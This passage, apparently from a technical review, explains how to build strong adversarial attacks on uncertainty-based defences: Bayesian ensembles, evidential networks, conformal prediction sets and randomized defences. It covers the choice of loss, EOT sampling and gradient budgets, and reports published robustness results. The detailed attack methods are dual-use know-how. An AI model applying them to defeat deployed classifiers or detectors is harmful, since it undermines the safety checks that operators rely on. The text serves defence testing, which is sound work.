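| 25% | 75% | 66.7% | 25% | 33.3% |
| 40% | 90% | 83.3% | 10% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The areas under the true curves are

$$\text{best}=\int_0^{0.5}\frac{0.5}{1-r}\,dr+0.5=0.5\ln 2+0.5\approx 84.7\%$$

$$\text{worst}=\int_0^{0.5}\frac{0.5-r}{1-r}\,dr=0.5-0.5\ln 2\approx 15.3\%$$

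A plain average over the hundred whole-number rejection rates gives 84.4% and 15.6% instead, a difference too small to matter.

The correction leaves Feng and colleagues' conclusions standing and, if anything, strengthens them. Their lowest scores under attack, between 15.2% and 15.5%, look a few points better than total failure on the old scale but are practically at the true floor. (A classifier that makes some mistakes on clean inputs has a slightly lower floor, which is why a score can dip below 15.3%.)

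The limits also depend on the share of test inputs that are attacked. If the share of clean inputs is $c$, and the classifier gets all of them right, the best value is $c+c\ln(1/c)$ and the worst is $c+(1-c)\ln(1-c)$. With 10% attacked inputs instead of 50%, the limits become 99.5% and 67.0%. A detector that the attacker has fooled completely would still score 67%, so an average selective accuracy means little unless the paper gives the proportions of clean and attacked inputs.

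## Build the attack loss from the defence's predictive distribution

An attack searches only for inputs that optimise its loss. A selective classifier acts on a label and an uncertainty score, so the attacker's loss should depend on those two outputs, computed the way the defence computes them. This is easy to get wrong when the defence has several members, because the attacker could average their votes, logits, probabilities, losses or gradients, and these averages can give different results.

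Suppose the three members of a two-class defence assign probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.99 to the correct class. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.63 and the right answer, while a majority vote gives the wrong answer by two votes to one, so the attack loss should follow the rule the defence uses. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) matches the attack to the output, using a version of PGD built for noisy predictions against conformal methods that add random noise to the input, and ordinary PGD against plain conformal prediction.

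### The loss of the average and the average loss

Most Bayesian defences and ensembles average probabilities. If $p_i$ is the probability that member $i$ gives the true class, the attacker could try to raise either of two losses:

$$\text{average loss}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M -\ln p_i\qquad\qquad \text{loss of the average}=-\ln\Big(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M p_i\Big)$$

Only the loss of the average is a function of what the defence reports. With two classes, the defence is wrong exactly when this loss exceeds $\ln 2\approx0.69$, because the averaged probability is then below one half. With three or more members, no value of the average loss, however high, guarantees an error. Two invented outcomes with three members show the difference:

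| Members' true-class probabilities | Averaged probability | Defence's answer | Average loss | Loss of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 | 0.66 | Right | 1.54 | 0.41 |
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.40 | Wrong | 0.92 | 0.92 |

An attacker who maximises the average loss would choose the first outcome, in which the attack has failed. The loss of the average ranks the two outcomes correctly. The average loss misranks them because one member's loss grows without limit as its probability approaches zero, although that member can remove at most a third of the averaged probability. The average loss equals the loss of the *geometric* mean of the probabilities, which is only 0.21 in the first row. A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean, so the average loss is never below the loss of the average, and a high average loss may reflect only the gap between the two losses.

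The gradients differ in the same way. Since $\nabla p_i=p_i\nabla\ln p_i$, the gradient of the loss of the average is

$$\nabla\big(-\ln\bar p\big)=-\frac{\sum_i\nabla p_i}{\sum_j p_j}=\sum_i w_i\,\nabla(-\ln p_i),\qquad w_i=\frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}$$

Each member's loss gradient gets a weight proportional to the probability the member currently assigns to the true class. In the first row of the table, the weights are 0.4975, 0.4975 and 0.005, so the member that is already wrong contributes little to the total gradient. Averaging the members' losses instead gives each member a weight of one third.

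The gradients that these weights multiply also vary in size. Each member's probability $p_i$ is a function of $z_i$, the amount by which the true class's logit exceeds the other's. The gradient of the average loss with respect to $z_i$ has magnitude $(1-p_i)/M$, so in the first row the member that is already wrong receives 98% of the total. For the loss of the average, the magnitude is $p_i(1-p_i)/\sum_j p_j$, which is 0.005 for every member in that row. That is a much better division, but the gradients for the two confident members are still small, and they vanish as those members' probabilities approach 1.

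A loss on the logits avoids this weakness, and summing it over the members can make sense. Carlini and Wagner's successful attack on dropout summed a logit loss over several masks. If the loss stops growing once a network gives the wrong label by a set margin, the fooled networks no longer contribute, and the attack concentrates on the others.

Feng and colleagues advise testers to attack the loss of the averaged prediction, at least when the loss is convex, as cross-entropy is. Carbone and colleagues (2020) instead averaged gradients over the posterior. Their code also had numerical faults, so we cannot tell from Feng's retest how much the choice of loss affected the result. Zhang and colleagues (2021) computed the gradient on a single randomly chosen member. When Feng's team corrected both this and the attack's nonstandard settings, the defence's accuracy on MNIST under a 15-step PGD attack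 at a radius of 0.16 fell from 11.4% to 4.2%.

"EOT" in a paper can mean averaging either the predictions or the gradients, so readers need to check which. Computing the loss of the averaged prediction as $\ln M$ minus the log-sum-exp of the $M$ members' log-probabilities avoids rounding errors when the probabilities are tiny.

### Entropy and mutual information

The loss term that lowers the uncertainty depends on which score the defence uses. (How to combine it with the label term is a separate problem.) For total uncertainty the term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, with gradient

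$$\nabla H(\bar p)=-\sum_c \ln\bar p_c\,\nabla\bar p_c$$

where $c$ runs over the classes. It needs no true label. As with the label loss, the attacker has to average first. Averaging the members' separate entropies gives expected data uncertainty instead, and an attack can drive that to zero while the members confidently contradict one another, which leaves total uncertainty high.

If the defence checks mutual information, the loss term is the mutual information. The attacker can lower it by making the average prediction more confident, or by making the members give the same unsure prediction. If every member gives a wrong class 0.6 and the right class 0.4, mutual information is zero and the input passes, even though total uncertainty is 0.97 bits out of a possible 1. An attack that lowers only total uncertainty would miss this easier option. It would still work if it lowered the total far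 enough, since mutual information can't exceed total uncertainty, but it could make the defence look stronger than it is.

### Evidence in Dirichlet networks

An evidential network outputs one Dirichlet parameter for each of the $K$ classes, $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K$. Their sum $\alpha_0$, called the precision, measures the total evidence, and the averaged prediction for class $c$ is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, use the precision and two other scores. One is mutual information:

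$$I=-\sum_{c}\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}\Big(\ln\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}-\Psi(\alpha_c+1)+\Psi(\alpha_0+1)\Big)$$

The other is differential entropy, which is low when the Dirichlet distribution is concentrated around one list of class probabilities:

$$h=\sum_{c}\ln\Gamma(\alpha_c)-\ln\Gamma(\alpha_0)-\sum_{c}(\alpha_c-1)\big(\Psi(\alpha_c)-\Psi(\alpha_0)\big)$$

$\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial, and $\Psi$ is the derivative of its logarithm. Both scores have exact gradients, so the attacker doesn't have to draw any samples. Worked values for two classes, with entropies in natural units, show why these defences need their own term:

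| Parameters | Averaged prediction | Total uncertainty | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.193 | 0 |
| 10, 10 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.024 | −0.80 |
| 1, 19 | 0.05 / 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.021 | −2.00 |

Multiplying both parameters by ten leaves the averaged prediction unchanged but cuts mutual information by almost 90%. A loss computed only on the averaged prediction gives the attacker no gradient in this direction.

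Kopetzki and colleagues ran PGD on the differential entropy of four networks that differ mainly in how they learn the parameters. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10, and the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers from the SVHN benchmark. The table gives the AUC for telling the two sets apart. The attacker altered only one of the two sets, changing each image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over an image shifts each colour value by about 2.3 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale.

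| Network | No attack | Familiar images altered to raise uncertainty | Unfamiliar images altered to lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| PriorNet | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| DDNet | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| EvNet | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

Every network's AUC fell below 0.5, so each tended to rate familiar images as less familiar than unfamiliar ones. EvNet was the most robust when the attacker had to lower the uncertainty, but its AUC still fell to 0.24 at a distance of 4.

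They also ran PGD on the label alone and concluded that none of their uncertainty measures could detect it. PostNet's results on CIFAR-10 only partly fit that conclusion. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve. When clean and attacked inputs are equally common, guessing scores 50% and a completely fooled detector scores about 31%. At a distance of 4, differential entropy scored 31.2%, but mutual information scored 80.7%. The label attack happened to lower one score and raise the other, so someone who had run only this attack might have recommended mutual information without trying an attack that lowers it.

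In the published version, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) report that adversarial training helped little but median smoothing made the networks significantly more robust. Median smoothing replaces an input's score with the median score over many noisy copies of it. An attack on such a defence therefore has to lower the median, and a loss on the score of the single unsmoothed input would again target the wrong output.

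### The size or coverage of a conformal set

A conformal classifier outputs the set of labels whose score $f_k(x)$ reaches a threshold $q$, which the defender sets on held-out calibration data. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that an attacker can reduce coverage, the share of sets that contain the right label, or keep the right label in and make the sets so large that they are useless.

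The attacker breaks coverage by pushing the true label's score below $q$, which maximising ordinary cross-entropy already does. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) describes this effect in network intrusion detection. If the threshold comes from clean data, coverage under attack is the share of attacked inputs whose true label still scores at or above it, and a strong enough attack can bring that share close to zero. To cause a confident error, the attacker must do slightly more and make a single wrong label the only member of the prediction set.

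Any actual attack gives only an upper bound on worst-case coverage, as it does on robust accuracy. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) defines a "restrictive" set whose coverage gives a lower bound. This set contains only the labels that would stay in the ordinary set at every point within the perturbation radius, so if it contains the true label, no attack within that radius can remove that label from the ordinary set. Computing the restrictive set requires a provable limit on how fast the scores change with the input.

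An attack on set size needs a smooth substitute for counting labels, because a count has no useful gradient. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, use a sum of sigmoids:

$$S_T(x,q)=\sum_{k}\sigma\Big(\frac{f_k(x)-q}{T}\Big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Each label contributes nearly 1 if its score is well above the threshold $q$ and nearly 0 if it is well below. As the temperature $T$ goes to zero, the sum becomes the exact size of the set. The OPSA attack is designed for an attacker who doesn't know $q$, so it uses the true label's score instead. Its aim is therefore to move as many wrong labels as possible above the true one. This differs slightly from enlarging the set, so an attacker who knows $q$ should use it.

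Bao and colleagues tested OPSA on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a target coverage of 90%. The table gives the average set size, out of ten labels, for three forms of adversarial training. PGD and OPSA both ran for ten steps.

| Training method | Clean images | PGD | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.00 | 7.06 | 7.29 |
| TRADES | 1.51 | 3.96 | 4.02 |
| MART | 1.29 | 5.19 | 5.40 |

OPSA did better than ordinary PGD, but only by 1.5% to 4%. On the network trained to resist OPSA, PGD produced the larger sets, 3.24 labels against 3.11. The differences are probably small because Bao and colleagues attacked the calibration images too. Any attack that lowers the true labels' scores then forces the defender to loosen the threshold, which enlarges every set. Coverage stayed near 90% throughout. If the defender calibrated on clean images, OPSA might lower coverage instead, but these results don't show whether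 it would.

*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows that restoring coverage this way can make a system less useful. The system it tests chooses among four options and either acts by itself or refers the case onward. Calibrating on attacked items brought coverage back to 90.0%, but the average prediction set grew from 2.4 options to 3.1. The system then acted by itself on 3.6% of items, compared with 44.6% under clean conditions. Reporting coverage alone would hide nearly all of this loss. The fix also assumes the defender knows which items the attacker will alter, and a defender who knew that could discard them instead.

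A test of a conformal defence should therefore report coverage, set size and the strength of any attack on the calibration data. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) derives conditions under which calibrating at one attack strength keeps coverage within a specified tolerance at another.

### An attack on any posterior expectation

The terms above each fit one kind of score. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) gives two general attacks that need only posterior samples and the gradients of the sampled models. The attacks work for regression as well as classification.

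Their point attack applies to any quantity that is an expectation under the predictive distribution. The attacker chooses a function $g$ of the input and the outcome $y$ (here any possible outcome, not the true label), and a target $G^*$, then looks for a permitted input $x'$ that minimises

$$J(x')=\|\mu(x')-G^*\|^2,\qquad \mu(x')=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\mid x',\theta}\big[g(x',y)\big]$$

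where $\theta$ stands for weights drawn from the posterior. Setting $g=y$ gives the predicted mean, and other choices give a probability or an expected profit. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla J(x')=2\,\big(\mu(x')-G^*\big)^{\top}\,\nabla\mu(x')$$

$$\nabla\mu(x')=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\mid x',\theta}\Big[\nabla g(x',y)+g(x',y)\,\nabla\ln\pi(y\mid x',\theta)\Big]$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x',\theta)$ is the probability, or probability density, that one set of weights gives to $y$. The logarithmic term appears because changing the input also changes how likely each outcome is.

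The gradient of $J$ is a product of two expectations, and the attacker has to estimate each one from separate samples. Suppose a quantity is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, so the square of its mean is 0. Multiplying two independent draws gives 0 on average, but multiplying one draw by itself always gives 1. At each step, the attack estimates $\mu(x')$ from one batch of samples and $\nabla\mu(x')$ from a fresh batch, multiplies the two to estimate the gradient, moves the input in the opposite direction and projects it back inside the radius.

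### Steering the whole predictive distribution

The other attack of Arce and colleagues starts from a complete distribution $\pi_A$ that the attacker wants the defence to report, such as one with the same mean and a wider spread. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $\pi_A$ to the real predictive distribution, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two are identical. The gradient is

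$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_A}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\nabla\pi(y\mid x',\theta)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\pi(y\mid x',\theta)\big]}\right]$$

If $\pi_A$ puts all its probability on the true label, this is exactly the gradient of the loss of the average, and an attacker who wants an error moves up it. If $\pi_A$ puts all its probability on one wrong label, moving down the gradient both changes the answer and lowers the entropy.

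A ratio of two sample averages is biased, even when each average is correct in expectation. To see how much this matters, take a defence in which half the posterior gives the true class 0.99 and the other half gives it 0.01. The averaged probability is 0.5, so the true loss of the average is 0.69. An attacker who estimates it from a few random members gets, on average:

| Members drawn | Expected estimate of the loss |
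|---|---|
| 1 | 2.31 |
| 2 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.75 |
| No limit | 0.69 |

With one member per draw, the estimate is the average loss, so an attack that picks one random member at each step optimises that loss, regardless of the formula in its code.

Arce and colleagues remove the bias with a multilevel Monte Carlo estimator, adapted from work by Goda and colleagues (2022) on the design of experiments. Let $r_\ell$ be the ratio computed from $M_\ell=M_0 2^\ell$ samples. The exact value is the limit of its expectation as $\ell$ grows, which they write as a starting value plus an endless series of corrections:

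$$\mathbb{E}[r_0]+\sum_{\ell=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}[r_\ell-r_{\ell-1}]$$

The attack can't compute infinitely many corrections, so it picks one level at random, with probability $\omega_\ell\propto2^{-\kappa\ell}$, and computes only that term. Dividing the term by $\omega_\ell$ makes the result right on average. To reduce the noise, the attack splits the $M_\ell$ samples into halves and takes the difference between the ratio from all the samples and the mean of the ratios from the two halves. Errors that the full set and its halves share largely cancel.

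The expected cost stays finite if $\kappa>1$. For each level drawn, the attack uses on average

$$M_0\,\frac{1-2^{-\kappa}}{1-2^{-(\kappa-1)}}$$

samples, or about $2.2M_0$ when $\kappa=1.5$. A larger $\kappa$ is cheaper but makes the estimates noisier, because the attack divides the rare terms by smaller probabilities. In a linear model whose exact gradient they could calculate, the estimates of both attacks centred on the right values.

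If the defence always uses the same known members, the attacker can compute the ratio exactly and doesn't need this correction. The correction also helps less with PGD in its usual form, which keeps only the sign of each gradient component, because an unbiased estimate can still have the wrong sign more often than the right one. Arce and colleagues use the full gradient, so their method benefits more.

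### Results in regression

Regression has no class label for an attack to change, so Arce and colleagues measured how close each attack came to its target. They tested Bayesian linear regression on three public datasets and set the target mean to twice the average response in the training data. The table gives the typical distance (root mean squared error) between the predicted mean and this target.

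| Dataset | No attack | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 5.94 | 4.07 | 1.39 |
| Energy use of buildings | 5.96 | 4.94 | 3.52 |
| California house prices | 2.27 | 0.36 | 0.025 |

For a linear model, the predicted mean is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the most it can move is the radius times the length of the weight vector, which explains these results. However, in a simulated example with true weights of −1 and 2, they report that a change of 0.2 raised the predicted mean from −0.5 to 1.9. With weights near those values, the mean can't move by more than about 0.45, so either that figure or the description of the set-up must be wrong.

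Raising the uncertainty was harder in the linear model. With 1,000 observations, almost all the predictive variance came from noise in the data, which changing the input can't affect. With only ten observations, the attack could push inputs away from the training data, where the model's predictions are less certain, but it didn't reach its target of four times the variance. It also had some success with 1,000 observations when the two input variables were almost perfectly correlated, although it shifted the mean as well.

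A small Bayesian neural network for wine quality was more vulnerable. Arce and colleagues imagine a winery that slightly misreports its measurements to a rating agency. At a radius of 0.5, the point attack raised the wine's expected value from about 1.4 to the target of 3, while a one-step version needed a larger change. They also ran an attack that targeted twice the mean quality and four times the variance. At a radius of 0.7, it raised the probability that the quality score exceeds 7.5 from nearly zero to over 0.9.

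### Digits against letters

For classification, Arce and colleagues trained a Bayesian network with two hidden layers of ten units on MNIST. They used notMNIST, which contains images of the letters A to J, as unfamiliar inputs. Without an attack, the network's entropy was low for digits and high for letters. They tried to raise it for digits and lower it for letters.

To raise the uncertainty, the point attack moved the averaged prediction towards equal probabilities for all ten classes, without using entropy in its loss. This lowers the sum of the squared probabilities, so it generally raises entropy too, but the two objectives aren't identical. The distribution attack used the same uniform target for the digits, and a target with all the probability on one class for the letters.

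Raising entropy was easier than lowering it with both attacks. At a Euclidean radius of 0.5, the attack on the digits left the network nearly unable to tell digits from letters. Lowering the entropy of the letters took larger changes to the input, though at 0.5 this attack also removed most of the difference between digits and letters. On an equal mix of the two, accuracy after rejection dropped sharply at every rejection rate. The distribution attack did better than the point attack on digits and about equally well on letters.

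The asymmetry agrees with Obadinma and colleagues' finding that lowering a classifier's confidence takes fewer queries than raising it. This may be because a digit becomes uncertain as soon as it nears any boundary between classes, while a letter becomes certain only when nearly all the members agree on one class. But the asymmetry varied by model in Kopetzki and colleagues' results above. Lowering uncertainty was clearly harder for EvNet, about equally hard for PostNet and PriorNet, and slightly easier for DDNet, so a tester should test attacks in both directions.

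### When the attacker knows less

An attacker who isn't sure which model the defender uses can average over several candidates, weighting each by how likely it seems. Arce and colleagues point out that their method allows this without changing the loss, since the candidates just add members to the average.

In their own tests of restricted knowledge, they instead computed each attack on one wrong or incomplete model of wine quality and applied it to the real model. For the point attack at a radius of 0.5, the table shows how far the expected value under attack was from the target of 3.

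| What the attacker had | Distance from target |
|---|---|
| The 7 most informative of 11 measurements | 0.43 |
| One third of the training data | 0.73 |
| The 7 least informative measurements | 1.36 |

An attacker who had all the data but the wrong network architecture did almost as well as one with full access. Attacks on the whole distribution also transferred well, except when the attacker had only the least informative measurements.

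By contrast, a further attack, tested on simulated data, failed at every strength. The attacker had a different sample from the same source and different prior assumptions, and tried to quadruple the predictive variance while keeping the mean fixed. The wine attack could move the mean as well as the spread, so it could get closer to its target distribution by moving the mean alone. That may explain the difference, and if so, the wine results are weak evidence that an attack on *uncertainty* carries over from one model to another.

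## Choose the number of samples and steps against random predictions

A defence that draws new weights or dropout masks for every prediction gives the attacker a different gradient each time. The attacker can average several gradients before each step, or take more steps with noisier gradients. Both use gradient passes, each a forward and backward run through one random draw of the defence. How the attacker divides these passes between averaging and extra steps can determine whether a defence looks better or worse than others. Randomness also makes it harder to tell whether an attack has worked, because an input may fool the defence on one draw and not on the next.

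### Why one random draw can mislead

The standard remedy is EOT, which Athalye and colleagues devised in 2018 to make objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints. At each step the attacker takes $n$ random draws $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n$ of the defence and averages their gradients:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g_t)\big),\qquad \hat g_t=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L\big(f(x_t;\theta_i),y\big)$$

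This original form follows the average loss. Following the loss of the average instead also costs $n$ passes.

With $n=1$, the gradient of the average loss is right on average but may be far off on any one draw. PGD makes this worse because if random error turns a small positive component slightly negative, that pixel moves a full step in the wrong direction.

Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, showed how much this can matter. Liu and colleagues had trained Adv-BNN, a Bayesian network, on attacked images. They tested it with a version of PGD that used one new draw of the weights at each step, and reported that it was more robust than an ordinary network trained the same way. Zimmermann repeated the test on STL-10, a benchmark of photographs in ten classes, then attacked again with gradients averaged over several draws. Each attack ran for 150 steps, and the defence averaged the predictions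 of 40 members to classify each attacked image. The table gives accuracy under attack at two radii.

| Network | Clean images | 0.035, one draw | 0.035, averaged | 0.07, one draw | 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, trained on the averaged attack | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |
| Ordinary network, adversarial training | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |

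The ordinary network isn't random, so it has only one result at each radius. Against the single-draw attack, Adv-BNN seemed to beat the ordinary network by 7 points at the smaller radius and 10 at the larger. The averaged attack removed the whole advantage, and at the larger radius Adv-BNN scored slightly lower than the ordinary network. Training on the averaged attack produced the best scores in the retest, but Zimmermann concedes that such a small lead may come from the choice of training settings.

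The reversal is partly because Zimmermann retuned the comparison network's training and got a stronger baseline than the original paper's. The fall in Adv-BNN's own accuracy doesn't depend on that baseline. His attack averaged the gradients of separate losses, so an attack on the loss of the average output might have lowered the scores further.

Zimmermann does not state how many gradients he averaged, so the averaged attack used more computation by an unknown factor. He notes that running for more than 150 steps did not help. The retest therefore shows that averaging strengthened a 150-step attack, but not how best to divide a fixed number of passes between samples and steps.

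### Dividing 800 gradient passes

Suppose the attacker can run at most 800 gradient passes for one image. Suppose also that one pixel's true gradient stays constant throughout the attack, and that each draw adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation five times the size of that gradient, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.2.

Averaging $n$ draws divides the noise by $\sqrt n$, so the averaged gradient has the wrong sign with probability

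$$p_n=\Phi(-0.2\sqrt n)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The attacker can take $800/n$ steps. Each correct step moves the pixel one step length forwards and each wrong step moves it one back, so the expected net movement is $(800/n)(1-2p_n)$ step lengths.

| Draws per step | Steps | Wrong sign | Net movement, in step lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 42% | 127 |
| 10 | 80 | 26% | 38 |
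| 40 | 20 | 10% | 16 |

The single-draw attack steps in the wrong direction almost half the time but still travels eight times as far as the attack with 40 draws. While the averaged gradient remains noisy, net movement shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of draws per step, so quadrupling the draws halves the distance.

A standard result on noisy gradient methods points the same way. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, cite it in their analysis of attacks. For a smooth, convex problem and a suitable step size, the error after $T$ steps is of order $1/T+\sigma/\sqrt T$, where $\sigma$ measures the gradient noise. If the attacker has $B$ passes in total and averages $n$ draws, $T$ becomes $B/n$ and $\sigma$ becomes $\sigma/\sqrt n$, which gives

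$$\frac{n}{B}+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt B}$$

The noise term now depends only on the total number of passes, and extra draws per step only enlarge the other term. With a large $B$ that term is small too, so the division hardly matters. (Attack losses on deep networks are not convex, and the result concerns steps along the full gradient, so this is only a guide.)

### When the example fails

The example measures distance travelled, but an attacker confined to a perturbation radius may not need to move a pixel far. If the step length is a tenth of the radius, the pixel starts only ten step lengths from the edge. All three attacks get it there, and after that they need to keep it close to the edge, since each wrong step moves it back. If we model this as a random walk that cannot pass the edge, the pixel's average distance from the edge is $p_n/(1-2p_n)$ step lengths, or 2.7 with one draw, 0.56 with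 ten and 0.13 with 40. The pixel therefore sits on average at about 73%, 94% and 99% of the radius, so averaging looks better here than in the example.

Smaller steps fix most of this. With a step of one fortieth of the radius, the single-draw attack needs about 250 steps to reach the edge and then stays at about 93% of the radius on average. An attacker can reduce the effect of noise by averaging more draws or by taking smaller steps, provided the run is long enough. A single-draw attack can therefore stop improving because its steps are too large, even though a stronger attack exists. This may be why longer runs did not help Zimmermann, although he did not report trying other step sizes.

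In a real attack, the gradient changes as the image changes, so even an accurate estimate is soon out of date. This favours taking more steps with fewer samples each. The best split also depends on the noise. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 2, a single draw has the wrong sign only 2% of the time, so averaging ten draws wastes most of the computation. At 0.02, even an average of 40 draws has the wrong sign 45% of the time, so 800 passes are too few however the attacker divides them.

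Skewed noise can reverse the answer. Suppose a pixel's gradient is −1 on 80% of draws and +9 on the other 20%. The mean is +1 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.25, slightly better than before. But an attack that uses only the sign of a single draw at each step usually moves the wrong way, and after 800 steps it has gone 480 step lengths in the wrong direction on average. If the same 800 draws are split into 80 steps of ten draws each, the attack moves about 41 step lengths in the right direction on average. Something like this could happen when a few members of a Bayesian network have large gradients and the rest have small ones.

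An attack on a defence that checks epistemic uncertainty also needs at least two random draws per step. Mutual information estimated from a single draw is always zero, because there is no second prediction to compare it with, so its gradient is zero too. An attack that uses one draw per step therefore gets no information about how to reduce disagreement, no matter how many steps it takes. It usually needs more than two draws, because mutual information estimated from only a few is too low on average. The loss of the average has a related bias, derived in the previous section.

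### Noisy gradients in real defences

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao et al., 2022) argues that most defences that randomly transform the input are not random enough to withstand even standard PGD without EOT. This fits the case of a high signal-to-noise ratio. If averaging makes no difference, the defence may have little useful randomness.

Sitawarin and colleagues studied a much noisier defence, which applies randomly chosen transformations, such as blurring, rotation and colour changes, to copies of an image and averages the class probabilities. They tuned it to be as robust as they could and attacked it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at a radius of 16/255. The original form of EOT reduced its accuracy only from 89.0% to 70.8%, while their own attack reduced it to 6.3%.

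Both attacks used ten draws per step, so the improvement came from three other changes. First, the improved attack replaced the average cross-entropy loss with the gap between the highest wrong logit and the correct one, computed on the averaged logits. Second, it used the skip gradient method, which gives less weight to gradients from some of the network's internal blocks and so makes the draws agree more closely. Third, it used momentum, which adds earlier gradients to the current one with declining weights. With a typical setting of 0.9, the weights add up to about ten times the current gradient's weight, so momentum gives some of the benefit of averaging without extra passes.

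| Attack on the Imagenette defence | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original EOT | 70.8% |
| New loss and skip gradient method, no momentum | 51% |
| Momentum only | 23% |
| All three changes | 6.3% |

Sitawarin and colleagues also measured how much the gradients varied between draws, and found that losses with less variable gradients gave stronger attacks. Of the four combinations of loss and averaging they compared, original EOT had the most variable gradients and was the weakest attack at every number of steps and draws they tried. Even their best attack needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where accuracy was 33.8% under original EOT and 29.9% under the new attack, so noise doesn't always hide this much of a defence's weakness.

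Averaging removes noise, but it can't correct a gradient that is wrong on average. Some transformations have no usable gradient, so attackers use the gradient of a smooth substitute, a method called backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Sitawarin and colleagues tested BPDA on a version of BaRT, an earlier random-transformation defence, that contained only transformations with exact gradients. All the attacks used EOT and 40 steps. Attacks with exact gradients reduced accuracy to 26.1%, while attacks with substitutes trained to imitate each transformation reduced it only to 65.3%. Computing gradients as if the transformations did nothing worked better than using the trained substitutes, reducing accuracy to 41.3%.

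Some successful attacks combine averaging with such an approximation, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. Tramèr and colleagues used both in 2020 against ME-Net, which hides random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. *Stochastic Security* (Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, 2020) reports that ME-Net classified 94% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 15% under this attack at 8/255. This is good evidence that ME-Net was weak without adversarial training.

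### How many draws are enough?

Published tests disagree on how many random draws an attack needs per step because the defences differ. Hill and colleagues tested a defence that puts each image through 1,500 small random updates before classifying it, and found that the attack stopped getting stronger at 20 to 30 draws per step. Against DRIFT, a more recent defence, 20 draws were probably not enough at the larger radii.

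*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) puts one of four small filters, chosen at random for each prediction, in front of an existing classifier. Guesmi and Shafique trained the filters so that their gradients point in different directions, which is meant to give an attacker who averages the gradients only a weak signal. The table shows a vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet as the number of draws increases, with the other settings fixed.

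| Radius | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 4/255 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

At 8/255, going from 10 to 20 draws still lowered the defence's accuracy by more than six points. For this network at 4/255, Guesmi and Shafique highlight an accuracy of 64.2%, from an attack that used five draws per step and BPDA, even though the filters have exact gradients. Their sweep shows that this figure is at least 25 points too high. The sweep didn't hold compute constant, because 20 draws took four times as many passes as five, and it doesn't show whether five draws with more steps would have done as well.

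If DRIFT chooses uniformly among four filters, a simpler attack is to run all four at every step and compute the average exactly, which takes less computation than five random draws. Five random draws miss at least one filter 77% of the time, ten do so 22% of the time, and 20 about 1%. These misses may explain much of the trend in the table. Drawing at random makes sense only when there are too many possible outcomes to list, as with dropout masks or a continuous posterior.

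The number of gradient passes is also an imperfect measure of computation. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, attacked purifiers, which try to remove adversarial changes from an image before an ordinary network classifies it. They computed adversarial images on one purifier and tested them on others, always with 40 steps and a radius of 4/255.

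| Draws per step | Time per image | Success against DiffPure | Success against JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 minutes | 49.0% | 67.4% |
| 5 | 2.3 minutes | 63.6% | 82.2% |
| 10 | 21.4 minutes | 67.4% | 84.8% |

Up to five draws fitted in the graphics card's memory and ran in parallel, so the extra draws added almost no time. Ten did not fit, and took nine times as long for a gain of a few points. A tester should therefore fill the available memory with draws before comparing longer runs. These are transfer results, so they do not show how many draws an attacker with full access to the target would need.

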